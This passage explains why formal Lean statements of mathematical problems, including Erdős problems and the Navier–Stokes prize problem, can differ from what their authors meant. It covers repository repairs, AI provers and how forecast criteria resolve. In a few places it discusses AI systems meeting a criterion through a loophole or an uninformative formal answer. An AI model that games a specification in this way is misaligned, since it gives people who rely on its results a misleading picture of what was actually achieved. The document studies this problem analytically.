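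Most of the pairs that Li and colleagues used came from ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 pairs introduced in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024). People had marked whether each translation in the set was right. Li and colleagues reviewed the labels of translations marked as right and changed 102 out of 471. At least eight of the changes reflect a stricter standard, because Li and colleagues required a match with the trusted Lean statement, while the original reviewers had compared translations with the English. Most of the other changes corrected errors that the original reviewers had missed, and the most common error was an extra claim in the translation.

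If the trusted statement contains a mistake, a translation that repeats the mistake will pass under this method, and a correct one may fail. Someone who brings a new problem to an AI translator has no trusted statement, and would need a person who understands both the problem and Lean to supply one.

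## Erdős problems in Lean: statements that did not say what was meant

A developer can test a Lean statement of a textbook exercise by proving it, since the solution is known, but can't do this for an open problem because nobody has a proof yet. Many of the open problems that AI provers now attempt come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand in papers and talks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on the Erdős Problems website. Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

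A resolution criterion for one of these problems therefore has at least three authors. Erdős posed the question, Bloom restated it, and somebody else translated Bloom's wording into Lean. The largest collection of such translations is Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open-source repository. Its paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), counts 7,559 statements in the current version: 1,642 open problems, 2,923 solved ones and 2,994 supporting statements. The Erdős problems account for 3,424 of these statements.

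Other people rely on these statements as a fixed reference. When an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July 2026, a formal proof of a statement already in the repository confirmed it. OpenAI used the repository's statement for its Navier–Stokes proof, and Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 Lean statements in its Erdős benchmark from the repository. A mistake in one statement can therefore mislead people who had no part in writing it.

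### Three levels of fault

Contributors have repaired 291 misformalizations in the repository. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them into three levels, according to where the fault began.

| Level | What went wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The informal text was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version departs from it | 252 |
| Underspecified | The informal text was accurate but left a convention unstated | 23 |
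| Source | The informal text was itself not what its author intended | 16 |

A typical translation fault concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The first line below is the original Lean condition and the second is the repair:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Lean gives every polynomial an endless list of coefficients, which are zero above the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial could meet the first condition. The corrected statement checks coefficients only up to the highest power. Of the 252 faults, 103 are of this kind, where the translator overlooks how Lean represents something. In another 140, the translator misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a condition. The other nine were mistakes with Lean's syntax, such as a misplaced bracket.

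One problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green relied on an unstated convention. Green asked whether, given two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, some number from the first set and some number from the second must add up to a composite number. He meant the question for large *N*, as any number theorist would assume, but the Lean version required a composite sum for every *N* from 1 upwards. When *N* is 1, both sets contain only the number 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

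*Formal Conjectures* remarks that a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject will find each level harder to fix than the last. They can repair a translation fault by comparing the Lean code with the English. Repairing a fault caused by an unstated convention requires knowing what specialists take for granted. If the source itself is faulty, the English and the Lean may agree, and only someone who knows the purpose of the question will see that both are wrong.

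About 87 percent of the 291 repaired faults were at the translation level, but these are only the faults that somebody found. Each Lean statement has its English version directly above it, so readers can spot a translation fault by comparing the two, but this comparison doesn't reveal a fault in the source. The true share of source faults could therefore be considerably larger, and the 87 percent figure may overstate how much language knowledge matters relative to subject knowledge.

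### Problem 124: an extra condition and a missing one

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev of the AI company Harmonic ran its prover, Aristotle, on Erdős Problem 124. Aristotle found a proof within hours, but published accounts differ on what it proved.

The problem starts from a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and the powers of each (1, 3, 9, 27, ...; 1, 4, 16, 64, ...; 1, 7, 49, ...). The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of these powers, with each used at most once. Erdős required every base *d* to be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) to add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

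According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The same proof therefore works without the hypothesis. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a less favourable account by the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that Aristotle had solved a "weaker version" of the problem.

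Both accounts are right, because they compare different texts. The extra hypothesis separates the Lean statement from the website's version, and the omitted one separates the website's version from an earlier paper, *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), whose question leaves out the smallest powers of each base, including 1. Bloom explained this in Nguyễn's Lean forum discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Erdős asked the easier version in two problem collections in 1997, and Aristotle's proof apparently had no bearing on the harder one.

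A short calculation shows how much easier it is. Put all the powers in increasing order. By a known result, Brown's criterion, their sums reach every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no later entry exceeds the total of the entries before it by more than 1. Let *x* be any entry above 1. For each base *d*, let *dᵐ* be its first power that is not below *x*. The powers of *d* below *x* add up to

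(*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

Adding these amounts for all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) total at least 1. The criterion therefore holds, which solves the easier problem. Without the 1s, the same calculation for bases 3, 4 and 7 guarantees a total of only *x* − 4, so this argument fails.

Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it in 1997, but called this "pure speculation". He also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it. Nobody can now settle which version Erdős intended, so the repository states the two questions separately. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* credits Alexeev and Aristotle only with solving the easier one.

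A Lean expert could have found the extra hypothesis by comparing the formal statement with the website, but only someone who knew the 1996 paper could have found the other discrepancy.

### Problem 728: a question with a one-line answer

The factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Problem 728 concerns how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. In the version on the website, *a* and *b* had to exceed some fixed fraction *ε* of *n*, and the gap had to exceed *C* log *n* for a given constant *C*.

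That version has a trivial solution when *ε* is less than 1. If *b* = *n*, then *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! is *n*!*a*!, which equals *a*!*b*!, so the division always works. The gap is then *a*, which can be as large as we like. *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as a mathematical error in the source, the only such error among the 291 repairs.

Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts how participants in the website's forum settled on a better question. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof he had obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. It resolved one reading of the vague wording, but the participants decided this was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they now considered the real problem. Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on January 6. Sothanaphan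 describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully resolved by AI acting autonomously.

The participants changed the criterion after seeing an answer, as Polymarket did with its note on the bitcoin sale. The change did little harm here because Barreto could try again and succeeded within two days. But it still took people who could tell a substantial result from a trivial one, a judgment that a formal statement should have made unnecessary.

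The repaired Lean statement requires the gap to lie between *C* log *n* and *C*′ log *n* for any two constants with *C*′ larger than *C*. This blocks the trick of setting *b* equal to *n* when *n* is large, because the gap is then *a*, which exceeds *εn*, and *εn* eventually outgrows any multiple of log *n*. The trick still works in some small cases. With *ε* = 0.01, *C* = 1 and *C*′ = 2, for example, it gives the solution *a* = 3 and *b* = *n* = 10, since the gap of 3 lies between 2.3 and 4.6. The whole statement remains difficult because it must also hold for tiny constants, where *n* has to be enormous before any whole number fits between the two limits, and the trick fails for *n* that large. The objection does not affect the AI proof, because the proof gives infinitely many solutions for each pair of constants.

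Anyone who can work with factorials could have found the trivial solution by trying *b* = *n*, but choosing how to fix the statement was harder. Sothanaphan mentions that trivial answers could also be excluded by requiring *a* and *b* to be at most (1 − *ε*)*n*. A non-expert would have had no basis for deciding which condition matched Erdős's purpose, and even Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* states only that the result appears to answer the question "in the spirit it was intended."

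### Problem 918: "at most" becomes "equal to"

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two linked points different colours. Problem 918 concerns infinite graphs and uses the three smallest infinite sizes, ℵ₀ (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. Erdős and Hajnal asked in *On Chromatic Number of Infinite Graphs* (1968) whether a graph with ℵ₂ points could need ℵ₂ colours when every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀.

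A paper that Erdős published the following year has "equal to ℵ₀" instead of "at most ℵ₀". A draft Lean version followed the later wording, and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found that this made the question trivial.

No graph can satisfy the later wording. If one did, any ℵ₁ of its points could be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. There are so many more points than colours that at least one colour would have to cover ℵ₁ points. No two points of that colour are linked, so they would form a part with ℵ₁ points whose chromatic number is 1, not ℵ₀ as the wording requires. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 918* calls the change a likely typo.

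The second paper also omits the requirement that a part keep every link between its chosen points. This makes the "equal to" wording even quicker to refute, because if we choose ℵ₁ points and delete all the links between them, one colour is enough. The omission doesn't matter once "at most" is restored, since deleting links never increases the number of colours needed. The repository still includes both versions.

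The corrected Lean statement in *Formal Conjectures* still differs from the 1968 question in another way. Erdős and Hajnal assumed the generalised continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sizes that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, but the Lean statement doesn't include this assumption. A proof that depended on it would answer their question but would not prove the repository's theorem. A set theorist would have to judge whether the omission is a mistake or a deliberate generalisation.

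### Problem 978: formalizing a question changes it

In the first three cases, one could look for a better version of the statement in an older paper or in the evident purpose of the question. The better version of Problem 978 came from trying to write it in Lean.

A whole number is free of *n*th powers if no *n*th power larger than 1 divides it. In *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (1953), Erdös studied how often the values of a polynomial are free of high powers. According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, he proved there that a polynomial that cannot be factored has infinitely many values free of (*k* − 1)th powers if its degree *k* is above 2 and is not a power of two. The open problem was whether the same is true of (*k* − 2)th powers.

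As the website first stated it, the answer is no, for reasons that have little to do with the real difficulty. If *k* is 3, then *k* − 2 is 1, and the only whole numbers that no first power divides are 1 and −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values only a few times. Higher degrees can fail as well. Consider

*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4) + 8.

This polynomial has degree 5 and cannot be factored. Any four consecutive whole numbers include two even ones, one of them a multiple of 4, so their product is always a multiple of 8. Every value of *f* is therefore a multiple of 8, which is 2³, so none is cube-free.

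*Formal Conjectures* reports that several attempts to formalize the problem led to a refined question on the website. The question now requires that *k* be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that, for each prime *p*, at least one value of the polynomial not be divisible by *p* to the power *k* − 2. The last condition excludes the example above.

The refined version may now be too narrow. The exclusion of powers of two looks like a remnant of the 1953 theorem, and it removes every polynomial of degree 4. One of these is *n*⁴ + 2. Its first two values are 2 and 3, so no square greater than 1 divides all of its values, and it meets the other condition. A proof of the refined statement would still leave open whether infinitely many values of *n*⁴ + 2 are squarefree.

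Mathematicians reading the original question would have filled in the missing conditions without noticing. A formalizer has to write them down, and may discover that nobody had worked out exactly what they were.

### Reviewers and test lemmas

Every contribution to the repository needs approval from human reviewers who between them know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Mathlib maintainers and other specialists audited the initial collection before its release in May 2025. Reviewers increasingly use language models to compare each statement with its source.

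The second defence is a kind of test suite for definitions. Contributors accompany each new definition with proofs of small lemmas that should obviously hold. The repository has 2,144 test statements and 608 that establish basic properties of definitions, together 36 percent of the collection. For the faulty definition of odd coefficients, a suitable test would be that *x* + 1 qualifies, and anyone trying to prove this would have discovered that it was false under that definition.

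A similar test would have exposed a faulty definition of "polynomial growth" for groups. The definition counted the elements reachable in *n* steps from the starting element and required this number to be at most *C* × *nᵈ* for every *n*, including 0. Only the starting element is reachable in zero steps, so the count is 1, but *C* × 0ᵈ is 0 for any positive *d*. The definition therefore excluded the integers under addition, the simplest infinite group, which should qualify. The corrected version starts from *n* = 1.

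Someone who can't read Lean could suggest such tests, much as the payroll manager could supply pay slips. They would need to know a few clear examples of the concept, which somebody else could translate into Lean. But these tests check definitions, and Problem 728 went wrong in how it combined definitions that were themselves fine.

Some problems ask for a value, such as the smallest number with a certain property. The repository leaves a separate gap for the answer, and Lean checks whether the answer is correct, but not whether it is informative. A solver could fill the gap with a formal expression meaning "the smallest number with this property" and then prove it correct. *Formal Conjectures* leaves it to mathematicians, or to AI systems with enough mathematical understanding, to judge whether an answer is informative.

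### Trying to prove and disprove each statement

AlphaProof regularly tries to both prove and disprove statements throughout the repository. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalizations. An unexpectedly easy proof suggests that the statement is too weak, and an easy disproof suggests a missing condition. If the problem already has an accepted solution, a disproof is close to conclusive evidence of a misformalization, because either the formal statement or the accepted solution must be wrong.

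An easy proof of an open problem is more ambiguous. In the forum discussion of Problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement before people got excited. He noted that the proof was very short, and thought it unlikely that most interesting problems have very short solutions. James Hanson replied that no theorem rules this out, and that even Fermat's Last Theorem might have an elementary three-page proof. Bloom concluded that the easier version of 124 was a real Erdős question and had probably stayed open because few people had seriously tried it.

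The repository's maintainers therefore inspect every result on an open conjecture by hand before accepting it as a solution.

### What an audit of 100 statements found

After the first benchmark release, the developers audited a fixed sample of 100 statements, combining repairs already made with further checks by people and language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements:

- Seven had small changes in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.
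- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

The four unprovable statements limit a perfect prover to 96 out of 100, and only the three weaker ones could inflate a score.

*Formal Conjectures* treats the 14 percent fault rate as a lower bound. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of roughly 8 to 22 percent. The sample of 100 entries contained no open problems, and 43 were tests or basic properties of definitions, most of which come with proofs. If all the faults were in the other 57, their fault rate would be about 25 percent.

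The developers leave faulty statements in a released benchmark and fix them in the next version, so scores remain comparable.

### Could a non-expert use a prover this way?

Someone who can't read Lean can still give an AI prover a statement and its negation and see whether it quickly proves either one. The cost is moderate. *Formal Conjectures* puts it at up to $100 per problem for its most elaborate system, AlphaProof Nexus.

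If the prover finds nothing, that is only mildly reassuring. Even an excellent prover would probably have exposed no more than six of the 14 faults in the audit: the four unprovable statements and the two with possible shortcuts. The other eight look like ordinary problems to a prover. AlphaProof's repeated runs on the same 100 statements produced no disproofs, although four of the statements could not be proved. The system was fairly small and ran without some of its usual training, and earlier checks may already have removed the easiest cases.

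A quick success is more informative, but how much more depends on how many sound problems the prover can also settle. Suppose that 14 percent of statements are faulty, that the prover exposes six in every 14 of these, and that it quickly settles 2 percent of the sound ones. The chance that a quickly settled statement is faulty is then

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.86 × 0.02) = 78 percent.

If the prover gets better and settles 20 percent of the sound problems, the figure falls to 26 percent. This is already a practical concern, since 17 of the 100 open problems that the developers chose as a fixed benchmark have moved to the solved category, three of them because someone found an old solution. As provers improve, an easy proof becomes weaker evidence that something is wrong with the question.

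The non-expert can learn more from the prover by asking for a plain-language explanation of its result. For Problem 728, the explanation would be that *b* = *n* makes both sides identical, which most people would recognise as a way around the question. For 978, it might be a polynomial whose values are all multiples of 8. Examples like these let people see a fault without reading Lean, as they did in the experiments on checking tests. Someone still has to decide whether to repair the statement by adding an upper limit, excluding certain degrees or going back to a paper from 1968.

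With Problem 124, this method would have given a non-expert very little warning. The proof was valid, and the Lean statement matched a question Erdős had published. The explanation would have been a correct argument with no obvious trick, and its shortness would have been the only sign that something was wrong.

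## The official statement of the Navier–Stokes prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, posed its problems more formally than Erdős, who often posed his in passing. In 2000 it offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems and published an official description of each. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, a leading expert, wrote the description of the Navier–Stokes problem. In September 2026 an AI system solved the problem as he had written it, but not in the form that most specialists had in mind.

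### What the equations describe

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid such as water:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and *p* is its pressure. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves along. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel, which are, in order, friction inside the fluid (scaled by the viscosity *ν*), differences in pressure, and any outside force *f*, such as gravity. The second equation means that nothing can compress the fluid.

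A flow is smooth if its velocity and pressure vary without jumps or kinks at any scale. It "blows up" if it starts smooth but its speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would show that the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules, stop describing real fluids at some point. Friction tends to even out a flow, and the open question was whether it always does so fast enough to prevent a blowup.

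### Four statements, any of which would do

Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the current copy of the official description, requires a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What a solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
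| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same as in A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force that dies away quickly | Some starting flow and force have no solution that stays smooth forever |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force that dies away quickly over time | The same as in C |

In A and C the starting flow must also die away quickly at large distances, and the fluid's energy must stay bounded. Fefferman's stated aim was to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Both tasks are made easier, because a proof of smoothness can assume there are no outside forces and a proof of breakdown can include one.

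As a result, C is not the opposite of A. If A is false, C must be true, because zero is an allowed force. But a proof of C would not settle A, because both could be true at once. Every fluid could stay smooth when no force acts on it, while some force makes one blow up.

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most specialists leave out the force when stating the problem because they assumed it would make no difference to blowup. Notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), state the problem without the force, only as the question of whether smooth starting flows stay smooth.

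### A missing condition on the pressure

Fefferman's text did contain a mistake elsewhere. For the repeating box, he required the velocity to repeat but forgot to require the same of the pressure. This allowed the pressure to fall steadily from each copy of the box to the next, pushing the whole fluid along. In *Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier–Stokes Global Regularity Problem*, Tao (2013) used this freedom to cancel the effect of the force, and proved that the question with a force was then equivalent to the question without one. As first worded, D was therefore much harder than it looked, because the force gave a solver no help.

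An erratum now supplies the missing condition, but adds it to the wrong equation. It names equation 8, which covers the starting flow and the force, instead of equation 10, which covers the solution. Any mathematician would see what the erratum means. But experts had been reading the problem statement for years before one found the original omission by comparing many versions of the problem.

### How a force could do the work

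C would be trivial if solvers could use any force, because they could write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over *f*. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* makes this point, then explains that the difficulty is keeping *f* smooth when the flow stops being smooth. Zhang (2024) accepts that his earlier blowup, which used a rougher force, might seem unsurprising for this reason.

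A single quantity *v* can illustrate the difficulty. Let *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches 100 at *t* = 0.99 and becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Its rate of change is 1/(1 − *t*)². If *v* obeys the equation d*v*/d*t* = −*v* + *f*, the force has to be

*f* = 1/(1 − *t*)² + 1/(1 − *t*),

which becomes infinite as well. If the equation is d*v*/d*t* = *v*² + *f*, the two large terms cancel exactly and the force is zero. A solver who wants to prove C needs a fluid flow that behaves more like the second equation, with enormous terms that cancel so well that only a smooth force remains.

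Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the neglected force might be enough to produce a blowup. They build a flow in layers, each with finer detail than the one before. As Tao (2026) describes the method, the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, so that each layer takes over in time to amplify the next. An infinite cascade of layers produces the blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces may add up to a rough one.

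By 2023 the two had proved a blowup with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. For another set of equations, which describe fluid in a porous material, their force was smooth in space but only bounded in time, as Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu recount. In the summer of 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI models to extend the method to smooth forces for both sets of equations, but not yet for Navier–Stokes.

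### The proof of C and D

OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that one of its internal systems had proved both C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company assigned A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D, the two alternatives in Fefferman's text with a force, to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

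In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force stirs it into a vortex. As the vortex spins faster, it narrows more quickly than it shortens. The fluid's speed grows without limit, but its energy remains bounded because the fast region shrinks. The flow and the force are both zero outside a fixed region of space. This construction proves C, and repeating a box that contains the flow in every direction proves D.

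The force has to keep acting until the blowup. If it stopped a moment earlier, the flow at that moment would be a smooth starting flow that blows up with no force, and A would be false. In OpenAI's construction, the force starts ever finer pulses as the blowup approaches. Each pulse is started by an exponentially small force and grows by drawing energy from the vortex. Scientific American reported that it was unclear whether anyone could extend the proof to a fluid without a force.

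### Writing the problem in Lean

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI didn't have to write its own formal criterion, because the public Formal Conjectures repository already had one. The Lean proof is in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, with instructions for checking the proof independently with comparator.

An earlier attempt to state the problem in Lean had gone badly. In *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, Joseph (2025) released Lean versions of the prize problems and, since he was not a mathematician, asked others to report inaccuracies. His Navier–Stokes statement was that one starting flow either stays smooth or breaks down. Kim Morrison replied that the alternatives should be that every starting flow stays smooth or that some starting flow breaks down. Joseph had also set the force to zero, which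 matched the specialists' habit but not Fefferman's text.

The corrected "either/or" was still a poor target, because a Lean proof can show that one of two opposites holds without showing which. Fefferman's alternatives would have the same weakness if someone joined them into one theorem. C follows if A is false, so "A or C" can be proved in a few lines without any fluid dynamics. Fefferman avoided this in prose by asking for a proof of one of the statements. In Lean, each statement has to be a separate theorem, or people must check which side of the "or" a proof establishes.

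In January 2026, participants in a forum discussion, Freeman's *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), found more faults in Joseph's version. Tomas Skrivan noticed that it counted a flow as smooth forever only if its end time equalled infinity, but also required the end time to be finite, so no flow could qualify. He also noticed that a solver could replace the region containing the fluid with an empty one, where every equation holds because there are no points to check. Any solution could then continue for longer, so no flow could break down.

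Mirek Olšák turned both observations into short Lean proofs and so disproved the whole statement. He said he knew little about the subject, and his proofs required only knowing Lean. But he thought experts would have to rewrite the statement, because the group had found these faults before looking at the deeper mathematics. A later collection, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, includes proofs that expose faulty versions. Each proof should stop compiling once somebody fixes the fault, so the maintainers can check that the repair worked.

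The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because its statement is much simpler. It is a single claim about one function, that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Fefferman's statement C refers to seven numbered equations and conditions. According to International Business Times, the certificate for Alpöge's proof covers both the statement and the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis, although his argument also proves a generalised version.

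### Solved as written, or through a loophole

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. On this reading, the official description invited solvers to prove C or D, and OpenAI's system did so.

OpenAI's proof does not answer whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, which many mathematicians wanted to know. Their disappointment is reasonable, and the result can also be read as the system finding a loophole. But the proof is not a false acceptance, because that would require the criterion's author to reject the result, and Fefferman, who wrote the criterion, accepted it.

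The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) also supports the literal reading. For most of the prize problems, a counterexample may earn only a small award if the problem survives rewording or the removal of a special case. This provision could have applied to a solution that exploits a loophole, but the rules exempt Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, for which the Institute uses its standard procedure whichever way the problem is resolved.

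Fefferman deliberately allowed a force in C and D. He explicitly set it to zero in A and B, and he wrote conditions on how quickly it must die away that only C and D need. But in 2000 he could hardly have judged how much the force would help. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity, or blowup. In September 2026, after Alpöge and Buckmaster released their first results, Tao described a blowup with a smooth force as widely expected in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post on his blog What's new, and he thought one without a force should be possible too.

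Tao's 2013 paper gave experts some warning. It listed the versions with and without a force as separate conjectures and noted that disproving a version with a force would qualify for the prize. He knew of only one way to deduce smoothness with a force from smoothness without one, which relied on the missing pressure condition. Anyone comparing the four statements could have noticed that two of them allow a force, but nobody could say how much this mattered until researchers had tried to exploit it.

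Fefferman could have closed the gap by setting *f* to zero in C and D as well, but this would have excluded OpenAI's proof, which he was pleased to see. The leeway he gave solvers also encouraged work on a method he now admires, since he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

### A blowup without the force

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, written with extensive AI help, that the equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster first compute an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution exists close to it. This is one of the routes specialists had expected to work, unlike the layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

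Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper runs to 79 pages and covers both open space and the repeating box. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean. As released, the Lean theorem assumes that a particular numerical profile exists, and Alpöge and Buckmaster said they would soon publish the data that certify it. In the meantime they published a hash, a short code that will let readers confirm that the data are the ones used in November. The theorem's statement includes this assumption, so a reader who looked only at its conclusion would overestimate what the Lean files prove without the data.

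A blowup without a force shows that A and B are false. It also proves C and D, because zero is an allowed force. The September and November results therefore count equally under Fefferman's criterion, although specialists consider the second a much better answer. A stronger theorem satisfies both readings of the official statement, so nobody had to amend it to settle the argument about the loophole.

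### What the Institute has to decide

The Clay Mathematics Institute published a "Navier-Stokes Announcement" on September 11, three days after OpenAI's. It began by recalling the launch of the problems in Paris in 2000 and described them as some of the hardest challenges facing mathematicians at the time. The Institute could not have awarded the prize that week even if it had wanted to. Under its rules, a solution must meet four conditions:

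- It has appeared in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
- It satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description.

The Institute decides whether a solution meets the last two conditions. If it thinks a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. The prize therefore depends on expert judgment as well as the precise mathematical statement. The Institute need not explain its decision and normally keeps its deliberations confidential for 50 years, so if it refused a prize because of the force, the public might not learn why.

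Lean can verify a proof within a day, but the rules give no special weight to a Lean proof. They let the Institute relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the published solution is probably correct. After the Riemann proof, the Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." The Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the Riemann prize.

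### Forecasts that wait for the Institute

A forecasting question on whether someone will solve a prize problem is easy to resolve if it names the Clay Institute as its source, but its author needs to read the Institute's rules, which require a two-year wait after publication. Suppose a question asks whether the Institute will award the Navier–Stokes prize by the end of 2028. The solution would have to be refereed and published in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2026, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, and the Institute would have to finish its own review on the day the two years ended. The question would almost certainly resolve to No, even though the problem as written was solved in September 2026.

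| What the criterion requires | When it could resolve to Yes |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of C | September 6, 2026, though the public learned of it on September 8 |
| A refereed journal publishes a proof | After the journal's review |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | At least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet |

OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Institute doesn't accept direct submissions anyway, and looks for published solutions itself. But the proof can't win unless OpenAI publishes it in a qualifying outlet. Anyone forecasting the award would therefore have to predict a company's publishing plans, a journal's speed and a committee's view of the force, none of which reveals much about when AI can solve such a problem.

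Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, but not the award of the prize. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Part of that wait may be the time they expected publication to take, so the date may not be as badly wrong as it might look after September. The phrase "operating independently" could also cause a dispute. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a success with the Euler equations, gave them that result and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents found the proof, but a resolver would have to decide how much of this help is compatible with independence.

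A $10,000 bet discussed in the January forum thread combined several of these difficulties. The bet was on whether David Budden, who had claimed to be close to a solution, would upload one to a preprint server during 2025. The Clay Institute also had to recognise the paper as a solution. Participants disagreed about whether "upload" would cover a paper that the server's moderators rejected. Even if Budden had uploaded a correct proof on time, the bet could not have been settled until at least two years after the proof was published in a qualifying outlet.
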